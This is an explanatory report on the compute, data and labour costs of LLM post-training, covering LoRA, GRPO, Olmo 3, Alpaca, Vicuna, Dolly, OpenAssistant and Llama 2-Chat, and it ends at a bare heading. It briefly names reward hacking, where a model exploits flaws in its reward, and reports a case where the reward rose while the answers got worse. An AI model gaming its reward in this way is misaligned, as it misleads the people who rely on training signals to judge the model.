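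Sun and colleagues added such matrices to the policy and the value model and trained 16.7 million parameters in all. At 16 bytes each, these parameters take about 0.27 GB of memory, compared with 224 GB for training both models in full. The frozen weights of all four models still take about 56 GB.

LoRA reduced the hardware for PPO from eight A100s to two, and training took about ten hours. The resulting model had a 47.5% win rate against an OpenAI model, as judged by language models. A publicly released model trained with full PPO scored 46.7%, and the instruction-tuned model that both started from scored 37.0%. The LoRA model trained for more steps than the released one, so the result doesn't show that LoRA is better, but it seems to reduce performance little, if at all.

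QLoRA, another method from 2023, also compresses the frozen weights from 16 bits to about 4. A 7-billion-parameter model then takes up roughly 3.5 GB instead of 14 GB, so a good consumer graphics card can handle instruction fine-tuning. The card has to convert the weights back to 16 bits whenever it uses them, which takes some time.

Santacroce and colleagues pointed out that LoRA makes some of PPO's four models redundant. The policy starts as a copy of the reference model, and with LoRA the two differ only in the added matrices. Switching these off turns the policy back into the reference model, so a separate copy is unnecessary. Switching off the value model's added matrices recovers the reward model in the same way.

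Their method, Hydra-RLHF, goes further by using one base model with two output layers, one for predicting tokens and one for scoring answers. PPO then needs a single frozen model and two sets of LoRA matrices. In their test, this reduced the memory for model weights from 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB per GPU. Using the freed memory for larger batches cut the total time per answer by 65%.

One drawback of Hydra-RLHF is that its shared base model has to learn from preference pairs from the start, so ordinary sets of demonstrations are not enough. The quality of its results also depended on the model. With LLaMA 7B, it averaged a 55.5% win rate against the other methods tested, compared with 50.7% for ordinary PPO with LoRA. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model, ordinary PPO with LoRA did better, averaging 56.6% to Hydra-RLHF's 52.3%.

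These 2023 results came from small, old models, but later work supports the main finding about LoRA. The 2026 review *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models* reports that LoRA performs about as well as full training in reinforcement learning, even at very low ranks. One proposed explanation is that reinforcement learning needs to store relatively little in the model. This is plausible, since a whole answer may receive only one score, whereas a demonstration gives the model something to learn at every token.

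In *SRPO* (2026), a model trained with LoRA reached 97.8% of the accuracy of a fully fine-tuned one on a mathematics competition, using roughly a third of the memory. The same paper cites earlier work in which LoRA fell 13% behind in large-scale instruction fine-tuning. LoRA may therefore work best in reinforcement learning, the stage that needs the most memory.

### GRPO

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) removes the value model altogether. The policy writes a group of $G$ answers to the same prompt, and the average score of the group takes the place of the value model's estimate. In the original version, answer $i$, with reward $R_i$, has the advantage

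$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}$$

where "std" is the standard deviation. Suppose two of eight answers to a mathematics problem are correct and earn 1, while the others earn 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so GRPO gives up PPO's attempt to work out which parts of the answer helped.

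Removing the value model cuts the memory needed for full training of a 7-billion-parameter policy from 252 GB to 140 GB. If an automatic check such as a test suite supplies the reward, the reward model isn't needed either. Ettinger and colleagues also dropped the KL penalty, which removed the need for a reference model. Without these three models, only the policy remains, and training it takes 112 GB, the same as instruction fine-tuning. However, they also ran extra copies of the policy to generate answers.

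It is less clear that RLHF can do without the reference model. Ettinger and colleagues found that training stayed stable without the penalty, but most of their rewards came from automatic checks, which are harder to exploit than a learned reward model. Sun and colleagues removed the penalty from PPO with a learned reward model and saw no loss in win rate. They suspected that LoRA was already limiting how far the policy could drift. InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained without LoRA, did need the penalty.

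| Method, for models with 7 billion parameters | Models trained in full | Frozen models | Memory before activations and caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| PPO | 2 | 2 | 252 GB |
| GRPO with reward and reference models | 1 | 2 | 140 GB |
| GRPO with automatic checks only | 1 | 0 | 112 GB |
| Instruction fine-tuning with LoRA | 0 | 1 | about 14 GB |
| PPO with LoRA | 0 | 4 | about 56 GB |
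| Hydra-RLHF | 0 | 1 | about 14 GB |

The figures for LoRA and Hydra-RLHF exclude the added matrices, which take up from a fraction of a gigabyte to several gigabytes, depending on their rank.

GRPO saves memory but requires generating more answers, since each prompt needs a whole group. If all the answers in a group get the same score, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from them. Ettinger and colleagues discard such groups and keep drawing new prompts until the batch is full.

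By 2026, small projects were combining LoRA and GRPO using free software libraries such as TRL and verl. *Plasticity vs. Rigidity* (2026) describes GRPO with groups of eight answers on a single 48 GB GPU, which has too little memory for full training. *TUDUM* (2026) describes a Turkish reasoning model with 27 billion parameters. The model was instruction fine-tuned using LoRA on four H200s, newer GPUs with about 140 GB each, and then trained with a variant of GRPO.

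In *Context-Aware RL for Agentic and Multimodal LLMs* (2026), each reinforcement learning run on a model with 7 or 8 billion parameters took 60 to 72 hours on four H200s, or 240 to 288 GPU-hours. At $2 per GPU-hour, that would cost about $480 to $580, less than Stanford spent on Alpaca. RLHF would add the cost of running a reward model, but the computing for a single small run is no longer a serious obstacle.

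### What each stage of Olmo 3 cost

Larger runs need far more computing. Olmo 3 is the best-documented example because the developers' report and a separate energy study, *The Hidden Cost of Thinking*, both break down its training. Olmo 3 includes "Think" models, which write out long chains of reasoning, and "Instruct" models, which answer directly. Both went through instruction fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. The rewards came from automatic checks and, for general chat, from a language model acting as judge, so the figures cover computing but don't include the price of human labels.

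| GPU-hours for the final runs | 7B Instruct | 32B Instruct | 7B Think | 32B Think |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction fine-tuning on reasoning (one stage for both versions) | 2,409 | 18,070 | 2,409 | 18,070 |
| Instruction fine-tuning on direct answers | 167 | 647 | none | none |
| DPO | 225 | 775 | 286 | 661 |
| Reinforcement learning, updating the policy | 472 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 27,400 |
| Reinforcement learning, writing answers | 3,305 | 2,853 | 4,880 | 68,500 |

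For the 32-billion-parameter Think model, reinforcement learning took 95,900 GPU-hours, 145 times as many as DPO. At the developers' rate of $2 per hour, that is about $192,000, compared with $1,300 for DPO. The true figure may be higher, because the energy study's hours correspond to about 18 days on 224 GPUs, whereas Ettinger and colleagues describe an initial run of about 5 days and a continuation of 21 days on 224 GPUs.

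Much of this expense comes from the length of the answers. During reinforcement learning, the Think models' answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens. In a typical run, generating a batch of answers took about 1,000 seconds, and updating the policy took 125 seconds. The team used 20 eight-GPU machines to generate the 32B model's answers and 8 to update the model, and the machines doing the updates were still idle about three quarters of the time.

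The Instruct models are closer to ordinary RLHF because they give shorter answers. For the 7B version, reinforcement learning cost about $7,600, compared with $330 for fine-tuning on direct answers and $450 for DPO. But this fine-tuning started from a model that had already been fine-tuned on reasoning examples. If both fine-tuning stages are counted, reinforcement learning took about 1.5 times as many GPU-hours as fine-tuning for the 7B model, and less than a third as many for the 32B model.

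Generating demonstrations and preference pairs with a model also takes computing. The Olmo team used about 4.9 million hours on a supercomputer's older, slower GPUs to generate synthetic data, most of it for stages other than reinforcement learning's rollouts. Anyone can now download the datasets. Reinforcement learning can't reuse old answers this way because it needs new ones from the policy it is training.

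Reinforcement learning sometimes takes less computing than instruction fine-tuning. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) reports about 17,205 GPU-hours for instruction fine-tuning and only 763 for the released reinforcement learning run. At a smaller scale, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues, 2026) puts the computing cost for a 4-billion-parameter model at about $0.0002 per demonstration and $0.0005 per reinforcement learning prompt. A group on a small budget can limit the cost by keeping answers short and stopping training early, though this may also reduce the gains.

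### Tuning and failed runs

Like most published figures, the 763 GPU-hours for the Indic model exclude discarded runs and retries. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* counts them for Olmo 3. Experiments and failed runs made up 93% of the GPU-hours for instruction fine-tuning, 97% for DPO, and 91 to 93% for reinforcement learning.

DPO evidently requires trial and error too, but the process is much more expensive for reinforcement learning. The development work took about 65,000 GPU-hours for DPO and 1.3 million for reinforcement learning. At $2 an hour, that is $130,000 compared with $2.6 million. These developers were designing a new recipe. A group that copies it will need far fewer experiments, but may still need some because the best settings can differ between pretrained models.

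Ettinger and colleagues say they had to run many experiments because the theory of post-training, and of reinforcement learning in particular, is poorly developed. For instruction fine-tuning, they tried four learning rates in parallel and had results after 36 hours. Reinforcement learning was too slow and expensive for them to test all the options, even with 1,024 GPUs. They worked out the mixture of training data on the 7B model and reused it for the 32B model. The first full run of the 32B model took about five days, and they lost at least one of those days to stability problems.

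A single setting can make a large difference. When Sun and colleagues changed LoRA's $\alpha$ from 64 to 1, the default in the software they used, the win rate fell by about 6 points, more than half of the 10.5 points that PPO had added to the instruction-tuned model's win rate. A newcomer who kept the default might have concluded that PPO was hardly worth the effort.

Reinforcement learning can also make a model worse. Santacroce and colleagues trained LLaMA 7B on questions from the Stack Exchange websites, and the model learned to repeat its answers. They tried several fixes, but none worked for ordinary PPO with LoRA. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the instruction-tuned model won 46.4% of the time and the PPO model 42.0%, with the rest tied. The reward had risen during training, so monitoring it alone would not have revealed the problem.

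Some faults are harder to spot. The Olmo team used one program to write answers and another to update the policy, and the two calculated slightly different probabilities for the same tokens. PPO and GRPO both depend on ratios of these probabilities, so the team had to add a correction to the training objective, one of seven changes they made to the original GRPO.

Improving the speed also took skill. The team wrote software that gave each GPU a new prompt as soon as it finished an answer, instead of leaving it idle until the longest answer in the batch was done. They estimated that waiting would have wasted up to 54% of the computing. Their first version was slower than the simple method it replaced, until they found that the GPUs were running out of prompts. This and other changes cut the 7B Think model's run from about 15 days to 6.

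Others can now use this code for free, and libraries handle much of the routine work. *Self-Rewarded Reinforcement Learning for Better-Structured Medical Explanations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes a PPO setup built with TRL, in which the policy and value model share one set of frozen weights, much as in Hydra-RLHF. But *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) still lists computing cost among the field's persistent problems, along with reward hacking, where a model exploits flaws in its reward.

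Developers who use a library still have to decide what to reward. *TUDUM*'s developers rewarded their model for reasoning in Turkish as well as for correct answers, and warn that too strong a language reward may compete with correctness. When Ettinger and colleagues trained only on prompts with precise formatting rules, their model got better at following such rules but worse at general chat. To find problems like these, someone has to test the model on other tasks and read its answers during training.

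For a small run, paying an engineer who can debug PPO can easily cost more than the hardware. Four GPUs at $2 an hour each cost $8 an hour, much less than the engineer's wage.

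## How Alpaca and its successors made instruction fine-tuning cheap

Instruction fine-tuning needs less specialist engineering than PPO, but it still requires demonstrations. If a person takes ten minutes to write each one and earns $15 an hour, 52,000 demonstrations cost $130,000. In March 2023, a Stanford team had an OpenAI model write that many for less than $500. The team then fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on them to produce Alpaca, at a total cost of under $600.

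### Self-Instruct

Stanford adapted a method from *Self-Instruct* (2022), in which Wang, Kordi and colleagues had a pretrained model write its own training data. They and their labmates wrote 175 tasks by hand, each with an instruction and one worked example. A program then picked eight instructions at a time, six human-written and two generated, and had GPT-3 add new ones to the list. A base model tends to answer a question with more questions, which makes it a poor assistant but was useful for generating instructions.

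GPT-3 then wrote an input and an answer for each new instruction. This worked badly for classification tasks. For a task like detecting grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote a correct sentence, so nearly every example had the same label. The researchers therefore had GPT-3 start classification tasks by listing the possible labels, then write an input to fit each one.

To keep the instructions varied, the program discarded any that was too similar to an existing one. It measured similarity with ROUGE-L, which in its usual form is

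$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2L}{m+n}$$

where $m$ and $n$ are the lengths of the two instructions in words, and $L$ is the length of the longest run of words that they share in the same order, ignoring gaps. "Write a poem about winter" and "Write a poem about the sea" share four words in order, so their score is 8/11, or 0.73. The cut-off was 0.7, so the program would have kept only one of them.

The process produced 52,445 instructions and 82,439 examples, many of them wrong. One of the researchers checked 200 examples and found that 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were acceptable. The instruction, input and answer were all valid in 54% of the examples.

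Fine-tuning GPT-3 on this data still raised its score on a benchmark of academic language tasks from 6.8 to 39.9, using ROUGE-L to compare its answers with reference answers. OpenAI's text-davinci-001, an early commercial model from the InstructGPT family, scored 40.8. Wang and colleagues also wrote 252 practical tasks, such as drafting emails, and judged the answers themselves. On these tasks, the fine-tuned GPT-3 gave an acceptable answer only 5 percentage points less often than text-davinci-001.

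Flawed data can work this well because most of the wrong answers were at least partly right or in the correct format. GPT-3 could still learn from them to respond to an instruction and then stop, even if it learned little about the subject. This fits OpenAI's view that such training mostly unlocks abilities the model already has, and the finding that results on the practical tasks nearly stopped improving after about 16,000 instructions.

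Better answers did help, however. When Wang and colleagues had a newer OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, rewrite all the answers, GPT-3 trained on the new answers did 10% better. Stanford built Alpaca on this idea.

### Alpaca's recipe

For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues started with the same 175 human-written tasks but used text-davinci-003 to write both the instructions and the answers. According to Stanford's notes on the code, they also simplified the process. They requested 20 instructions at once, which spread the cost of a long prompt over 20 tasks. They also stopped treating classification tasks separately and generated only one example per instruction. The resulting 52,000 demonstrations cost less than one cent each, and the programmer Simon Willison noted that the set fitted in a 21.7 MB file.

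During training, the model sees each demonstration as one continuous text. Here is one from the dataset, split into its parts:

| Part of the text | Content | Counts towards the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed opening | A sentence explaining that an instruction and an input follow, then "Write a response that appropriately completes the request." | no |
| Instruction | Identify the odd one out. | no |
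| Input | Twitter, Instagram, Telegram | no |
| Response | Telegram, followed by a marker that ends the text | yes |

Every demonstration that has an input begins with the same opening, and the roughly 60% without an input begin with a slightly shorter one. Training makes the model more likely to write "Telegram" and then stop. When someone later uses Alpaca, the software adds the same opening to the request and leaves the response blank for the model to fill in.

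The team trained Alpaca on the data three times in batches of 128, for a total of only about 1,200 model updates. Training examples were limited to 512 tokens, so Alpaca was not trained on long documents. Training took three hours on eight A100s, or 24 GPU-hours, and cost less than $100.

### A tie with text-davinci-003

To test Alpaca, the five student authors compared its answers with those of text-davinci-003 on the practical tasks from *Self-Instruct*, without knowing which model had written each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons to text-davinci-003's 89. Taori and colleagues wrote that the result surprised them, given how small Alpaca was.

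A tie over 179 comparisons is weak evidence that two models are equally good. Even if every comparison were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 7 percentage points, so Alpaca's true win rate could be from 43% to 58%. The evaluation set has 252 tasks, and it is unclear from the announcement whether the other 73 were ties or the students skipped them.

The test had other problems besides its small sample. The students were judging their own model, and although they didn't know which model had produced each answer, they may have shared a view of what a good answer looks like. Every task was a single request, so the test didn't measure how Alpaca handled follow-up questions. The tasks all came from the research group that had written the seeds for Alpaca's training data, although the group wrote those seeds without looking at the test.

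A quick comparison may also favour a model that imitates the one it is compared with. Alpaca had learned to write like text-davinci-003, and a fluent but false answer can look as good as a correct one unless the judge checks the facts. Taori and colleagues noticed that Alpaca seemed to make things up often, even compared with text-davinci-003. For example, it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, although Dodoma replaced it in 1974. They acknowledged that their evaluation was limited and put a demo online partly so that others could look for failures.

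Stanford closed the Alpaca demo on 21 March 2023, after eight days, citing the cost of hosting it and "the inadequacies of our content filters". The demo used OpenAI's moderation service to screen Alpaca's output, and the model itself had no safety training. Alpaca was cheap to train, but hosting it added a continuing cost because the team had to pay for GPUs for as long as the public used it.

Alpaca's code stayed online, and more than 2,400 people had copied it by early April, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). One spin-off, Alpaca-LoRA, used LoRA for training, and its developer said the model could run on a Raspberry Pi, a $55 computer.

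### What the $600 left out

The $600 covers OpenAI's charges and the rented GPUs, but not the researchers' pay, which would have come to many times that amount. According to The Stanford Daily, five PhD students and three faculty members worked on Alpaca, and the project took a little under two months. Developers who copy the method need far less time, so they avoid most of this labor cost.

The pretrained model was a much bigger omission. Meta's paper *LLaMA* (2023) puts the final training run of LLaMA 7B at 82,432 GPU-hours on A100s, about 3,400 times as many as Alpaca's fine-tuning. At $2 an hour, that comes to about $165,000, excluding experiments and failed runs. Meta estimated that developing all four sizes of LLaMA used about 2,638 megawatt-hours of electricity, only 777 of them for the final runs. If the 7B model took a proportional share of the other work, its full computing cost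 was closer to $560,000.

Most of Alpaca's ability probably came from this pretraining. Tatsunori Hashimoto, one of the faculty members, told The Stanford Daily that much of its performance came from LLaMA and that the base model was "still a key bottleneck". Meta's experiment supports Hashimoto's view. The largest LLaMA could already follow basic instructions before any fine-tuning, and brief fine-tuning raised its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects, from 63.4% to 68.9%.

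Alpaca also owed something to RLHF, though how much depends on how OpenAI trained text-davinci-003. The InstructGPT paper describes PPO, so many people assumed that OpenAI had trained every InstructGPT model it sold with it. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, corrected that assumption for text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002. Commenters there, citing OpenAI's documentation, reported that OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 by supervised learning on human demonstrations and on model answers that labellers had rated 7 out of 7.

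OpenAI used RLHF to train text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's data. Scale AI, which had helped to supply the human comparisons, confirms in *How Much Better is OpenAI's Newest GPT-3 Model?* that the training used PPO. Stanford didn't run RLHF itself, but LLaMA learned to imitate answers from a model that OpenAI had already adjusted to suit human labellers.

A model trained on another model's answers picks up that model's skills and also some of its style, including quirks that the reward model encouraged. Taori and colleagues observed that Alpaca's answers were usually shorter than ChatGPT's, and attributed this to the length of text-davinci-003's answers.

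It is hard to tell how much Alpaca gained from human feedback in particular. The closest evidence is the 10% improvement in *Self-Instruct* when text-davinci-003 rewrote GPT-3's answers. The instructions and the student model stayed the same, so the gain came from the answers. But RLHF was not the only difference between text-davinci-003 and GPT-3, so it probably explains only part of the 10%. On the other hand, GPT-3 was a strong teacher even without human feedback, because it was 25 times the size of LLaMA 7B. Wang and colleagues warn that their method may work best with large models, so LLaMA 7B might have done much worse at teaching itself.

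Stanford paid $600 to make Alpaca, and anyone else with LLaMA and an OpenAI account could have done it for about the same. That figure excludes the cost of the pretraining, which Meta had already paid for, and of the human feedback, which OpenAI had paid for. Stanford had access to LLaMA under a research licence and to OpenAI's model through a paid service, both of which came with restrictions.

### Terms on training with a model's answers

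Taori and colleagues banned commercial use of Alpaca because LLaMA's licence was non-commercial, OpenAI's terms prohibited using its models' output to develop competing models, and Alpaca lacked adequate safety measures. Stanford also had no right to distribute LLaMA. According to its later notes, it eventually released only the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's, along with code for combining them with LLaMA's weights, so only people who have LLaMA can use the release.

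Developers can avoid the first restriction by choosing a base model with a more permissive licence. The restriction on copying answers has lasted longer. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), which took effect on 1 January 2026, give users ownership of the output but forbid them to use it "to develop models that compete with OpenAI". OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* include the same rule.

Business customers and developers who build on OpenAI's models, as Stanford did, sign a separate agreement. The May 2025 version also bans competing models, except for a "Permitted Exception". An earlier version, the *Business Terms*, specified two exceptions. Customers could train models that classify or organise data, provided they didn't distribute them, and could fine-tune OpenAI's own models through its service. Neither exception would cover an assistant that anyone can download.

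OpenAI's main rivals have similar rules. Anthropic's commercial terms forbid customers to train competing AI models without its approval, as recorded in May 2026 by ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* prohibit using the service to develop models that compete with it, and a 2026 ConductAtlas summary still lists that ban.

It is less clear how these rules apply in practice. The terms don't define when a model competes, and a free 7-billion-parameter research model barely competes with OpenAI's products. The user also owns the output, so the restriction depends on the user's contract with the provider. Someone who downloads a dataset that another person generated may never have agreed to it. In 2023, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI alignment, told The Stanford Daily that such a restriction was a legal prospect "that's never been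 tested".

Providers can still enforce the rules without winning in court, by closing the account of anyone who breaks them. A company that sells a model also has more to lose from a legal dispute than a student does. Businesses therefore had reason to want instruction data that no commercial model had generated.

### Vicuna, Dolly and OpenAssistant

Within about five weeks after Alpaca came out, three projects had released assistants built on very different data, and two of the three did not copy a commercial model.

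Vicuna, from researchers at Berkeley and several other universities, still depended on OpenAI but replaced Alpaca's artificial tasks with real conversations. The team collected about 70,000 chats that ChatGPT users had posted on a website called ShareGPT. These conversations had follow-up questions and longer answers, so the team raised the maximum length from Alpaca's 512 tokens to 2,048. Training cost about $140 for the 7-billion-parameter version and $300 for the 13-billion-parameter version.

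The data cost the Vicuna team nothing, because ChatGPT's users had written the questions and ChatGPT had written the answers. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT with RLHF, so Vicuna benefited indirectly from human feedback, as Alpaca had. Vicuna's users faced the same doubt about OpenAI's terms. The team chose not to publish the conversations.

Databricks, a company that sells data software, ran into the licensing problem because it had trained its first Dolly model on Alpaca's data, which ruled out commercial use. For Dolly 2.0, more than 5,000 Databricks employees wrote about 15,000 demonstrations in March and April 2023, with prizes for the most productive contributors. The demonstrations covered tasks such as brainstorming, summarising and answering questions about a passage from Wikipedia. Databricks released the data under a licence that allows commercial use, and used it to fine-tune Pythia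 12B, a base model whose licence also allows commercial use.

Databricks didn't publish what the data cost. At ten minutes per demonstration and $15 an hour, the writing would have cost about $37,500, and software employees earn much more than $15 an hour. Few open-source groups have 5,000 employees to write demonstrations, but anyone can now download the ones Databricks collected. Databricks admitted that Dolly 2.0 was not very strong. Its base model was weaker than LLaMA, and its demonstrations lacked the polish of a commercial assistant's responses.

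The German non-profit LAION went further with OpenAssistant and tried to reproduce the data for all of RLHF. More than 13,500 volunteers contributed through a website. One volunteer wrote a prompt, several others wrote competing replies, and others continued the conversation from there. Volunteers also rated the messages and ranked the replies to each prompt. The first release had 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings, under a licence that allows commercial use.

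Unlike the Alpaca, Vicuna and Dolly data, OpenAssistant's data includes rankings that can be used to train a reward model. The OpenAssistant team used them to train reward models and then run PPO. A group that couldn't afford labellers could download the rankings along with the demonstrations.

OpenAssistant's volunteers worked for free, but they were not a representative group. About seven in ten of their messages were in English or Spanish, and in a survey of contributors, 89% identified as male and the median age was 26. A reward model fitted to their rankings would learn that group's preferences. If each message took five minutes to write, paying the volunteers $15 an hour would have cost about $200,000, not counting rating or ranking.

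| Project | Data | Who wrote the prompts | Who wrote the answers | Published cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca | 52,000 demonstrations | text-davinci-003, from 175 human-written tasks | text-davinci-003 | under $500 for data, under $100 for training |
| Vicuna | about 70,000 conversations | ChatGPT users | ChatGPT | data free, about $140 to $300 for training |
| Dolly 2.0 | about 15,000 demonstrations | Databricks employees | Databricks employees | none for the data |
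| OpenAssistant | 161,443 messages, with rankings | volunteers | volunteers | none, the writers were unpaid |

Other researchers looked for ways to get a large dataset without copying a commercial assistant or recruiting thousands of writers. *Principle-Driven Self-Alignment of Language Models from Scratch with Minimal Human Supervision* (2023) went back to the original form of Self-Instruct, in which the pretrained model writes its own data. To get more variety, the researchers had the model first invent topics and then write instructions on each one.

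In *Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2023) started with answers instead of instructions. They took passages that people had already published on the web and had a model write an instruction that each passage might answer. The model then rated the resulting pairs so that the researchers could keep the best. They needed only a small seed set to start, for which they used 3,200 top-ranked replies from OpenAssistant. On the Alpaca leaderboard, the LLaMA models they trained this way beat every other LLaMA-based model that didn't use answers from a stronger model. OpenAssistant's rankings were useful even for plain instruction fine-tuning, because researchers could use them to choose which demonstrations to keep.

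### Instruction data in 2025 and 2026

Model-written data has since largely replaced human-written data. Soon after ChatGPT's release, the best results came from human-written sets with as few as 10,000 examples, such as Hugging Face's No Robots. The RLHF Book now says that large synthetic datasets work best on most tasks. It suggests using about a million prompts, roughly 20 times as many as Alpaca had, with returns diminishing quickly beyond that.

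The Allen Institute for AI released Tülu 3 in late 2024 with a dataset close to that size, about 939,000 prompts. The dataset combines many earlier collections with new exercises in mathematics, coding and precise instruction-following. Models such as GPT-4o wrote much of the new material. OpenAssistant and No Robots account for less than 2% of the mixture. A year later, the institute's datasets for the Olmo 3 Think and Instruct models had more than two million examples each.

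Developers also have a better choice of teacher models. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025 under a licence that expressly allows people to train other models on its output. Alibaba's QwQ-32B, another reasoning model with a permissive licence, generated the answers in OpenThoughts3, a public set of 1.2 million examples. A company that uses such data doesn't have to worry about OpenAI's or Anthropic's terms.

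These teachers remove the legal problem, but the student still depends on training that someone else paid for. DeepSeek, for example, fine-tuned six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families on about 800,000 examples it had prepared with R1. It used no reinforcement learning on the smaller models, but they gained much of the benefit of R1's reinforcement learning through imitation, just as Alpaca had benefited from OpenAI's RLHF. The main difference is that most of R1's rewards came from automatic checks, so the students mainly gained reasoning skill.

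Reasoning data is more expensive to generate than Alpaca's short answers. A million answers of 10,000 tokens each contain 10 billion tokens, which would cost about $22,000 at R1's launch price of $2.19 per million output tokens, or just over two cents per answer. A careful developer would spend more, because they would generate extra answers and discard the wrong ones. If the developer publishes the dataset, others can use it without paying to generate it again.

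The RLHF Book recommends prompts that resemble the tasks the model will face, so a ready-made set won't suit every purpose. A hospital that wants help with discharge letters would probably need its own examples. A model could write thousands of them for a few cents each, but the hospital's staff would then have to check them. A group that stops after instruction fine-tuning needs cleaner data than a laboratory that goes on to preference training, because the laboratory can correct some errors in the later stages.

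## Llama 2-Chat, an openly released model trained with RLHF

Meta released Llama 2-Chat in July 2023, four months after Alpaca came out, and trained it with instruction fine-tuning followed by five rounds of RLHF. People often list the two together as open-source models made by instruction fine-tuning, which leaves out Llama 2-Chat's RLHF. The mistake is easy to make because Meta calls the finished models "fine-tuned". In an appendix to its paper, *Llama 2* (Touvron, Martin and colleagues, 2023), Meta also credits "instruction fine-tuning" with removing nearly all toxic output from models that had also gone through RLHF.

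Llama 2-Chat illustrates what RLHF costs a company that can afford it, and what everyone else gets when that company releases the model openly. It is a poor example of how developers avoid that cost.

### 27,540 demonstrations

Meta's researchers started with public instruction data, as a small group would, but found much of it too narrow or too low in quality for training a conversational assistant. Their results improved when they set aside millions of these examples and used several thousand better ones from paid vendors. Data quality also varied enough between vendors to make a marked difference to the finished model.

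Meta stopped collecting human-written demonstrations at 27,540, about twice as many as OpenAI used for InstructGPT. By then its researchers had compared 180 human-written answers with answers from the fine-tuned model, and they were surprised to find that the model's answers were often about as good. Paying people to write more answers would have taught the model little, so Meta shifted the labelling effort to having people compare the model's answers.

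### 1.4 million comparisons

For each comparison, a labeller wrote a prompt, read two answers and chose one. The answers came from two versions of the model, with different amounts of randomness, so they wouldn't be too alike. The labeller also rated the chosen answer as significantly better, better, slightly better, or negligibly better. Some labellers judged helpfulness, while others judged safety and tried to write prompts that would provoke a harmful answer.

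Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons in 14 weekly batches. The batches grew from 5,561 comparisons to 249,356 as the vendors added labellers and the labellers got faster. Almost half of the comparisons came in the last three weeks.

Later comparisons were harder to make. The average example grew from 547 tokens in the first batch to 1,008 in the last, partly because Meta asked for longer conversations. Labellers also increasingly said they could barely tell which answer was better, because both now came from good models. Each comparison therefore took more reading and probably improved the reward model less.

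Meta trained one reward model for helpfulness and another for safety, because a single model would have had to reward both answering and refusing. It also made use of the strength ratings, which most teams throw away. The loss for a pair became

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(x,y_w) - r_\theta(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

where the margin $m$ is larger when the labeller had a stronger preference. If the better answer scores two points higher, the loss is 0.13 without a margin but 0.31 with a margin of 1, so training keeps pushing the scores apart. The gain was small. Accuracy on helpfulness comparisons rose from 62.5% to 63.0%.

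| Accuracy on Meta's held-out comparisons | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |
| OpenAssistant's reward model | 53.8% | 53.4% |
| GPT-4, asked to pick the better answer | 58.6% | 58.1% |
| Meta's helpfulness reward model | 63.2% | 62.8% |
| Meta's safety reward model | 56.2% | 64.5% |

These accuracies are low partly because many of the pairs were nearly tied. When labellers had marked one answer as significantly better, the helpfulness model matched their choice 80.7% of the time and the safety model 94.3%. Accuracy was still rising when the data ran out, so Meta could have improved the models by buying more comparisons.

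The rows above Meta's are more important for a small group. OpenAssistant's free reward model did only slightly better than guessing on Llama 2-Chat's answers. GPT-4, which wasn't trained on Meta's comparisons, came within five points of Meta's helpfulness model. Even in 2023, a language model could replace some of the human judgement Meta was paying for.

Meta also used public comparison datasets to train its first reward models, before its own data arrived. It kept some of this public data in the training mixture afterwards because the data did not harm the reward models.

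### Rejection sampling, with PPO at the end

The five versions of the RLHF model are called V1 to V5. Up to V4, Meta didn't use PPO at all. It used rejection sampling, in which the current model writes $K$ answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the best:

$$y^* = \underset{y \in \{y_1,\dots,y_K\}}{\arg\max}\ r_\theta(x,y)$$

The developers then fine-tune the model on $y^*$ with the same kind of loss as in instruction fine-tuning. In effect, the model generates its own demonstrations and the reward model selects which ones to train on.

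The gain from picking the best of several answers depends on how far it scores above the typical one. If scores followed a normal distribution, the best of 10 answers would score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average, and the best of 100 about 2.5. Generating ten times as many answers therefore adds only about one standard deviation, so returns diminish quickly. More randomness in the sampling also helps, up to a point, because it spreads the scores out.

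Rejection sampling is much easier to run than PPO. Generating answers, scoring them and training can happen one after another, so the models don't have to share memory, and there is no value model. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, called it probably the simpler place to start with RLHF, but added that it doesn't work without a very good reward model. It is also slower to build on its own improvements, because all the answers in a round come from the model as it was at the start, whereas PPO generates each batch with the newly updated policy.

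Meta trained V3 only on answers from V2, and V3 was worse than earlier versions at writing rhyming poems. The reward had been going up, so the researchers found the problem by reading the output. In later rounds they included the best answers from all earlier versions. They say this fixed the problem, but they give no figures.

Meta used rejection sampling only on the 70-billion-parameter model. It fine-tuned the smaller models, including the 7B, on the answers selected from the 70B model, much as Stanford had trained Alpaca on answers from text-davinci-003.

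After V4, Meta ran PPO on top of the rejection-sampled model. The reward came from the safety model if the prompt was marked as risky or the answer's safety score was below 0.15, and from the helpfulness model otherwise. As in InstructGPT, a KL penalty limited drift from the starting model. Lambert, writing on Interconnects, read Meta's charts as showing only a small improvement from PPO. Most of the progress had come from rejection sampling, which is more like instruction fine-tuning than PPO is.

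### What the rounds cost

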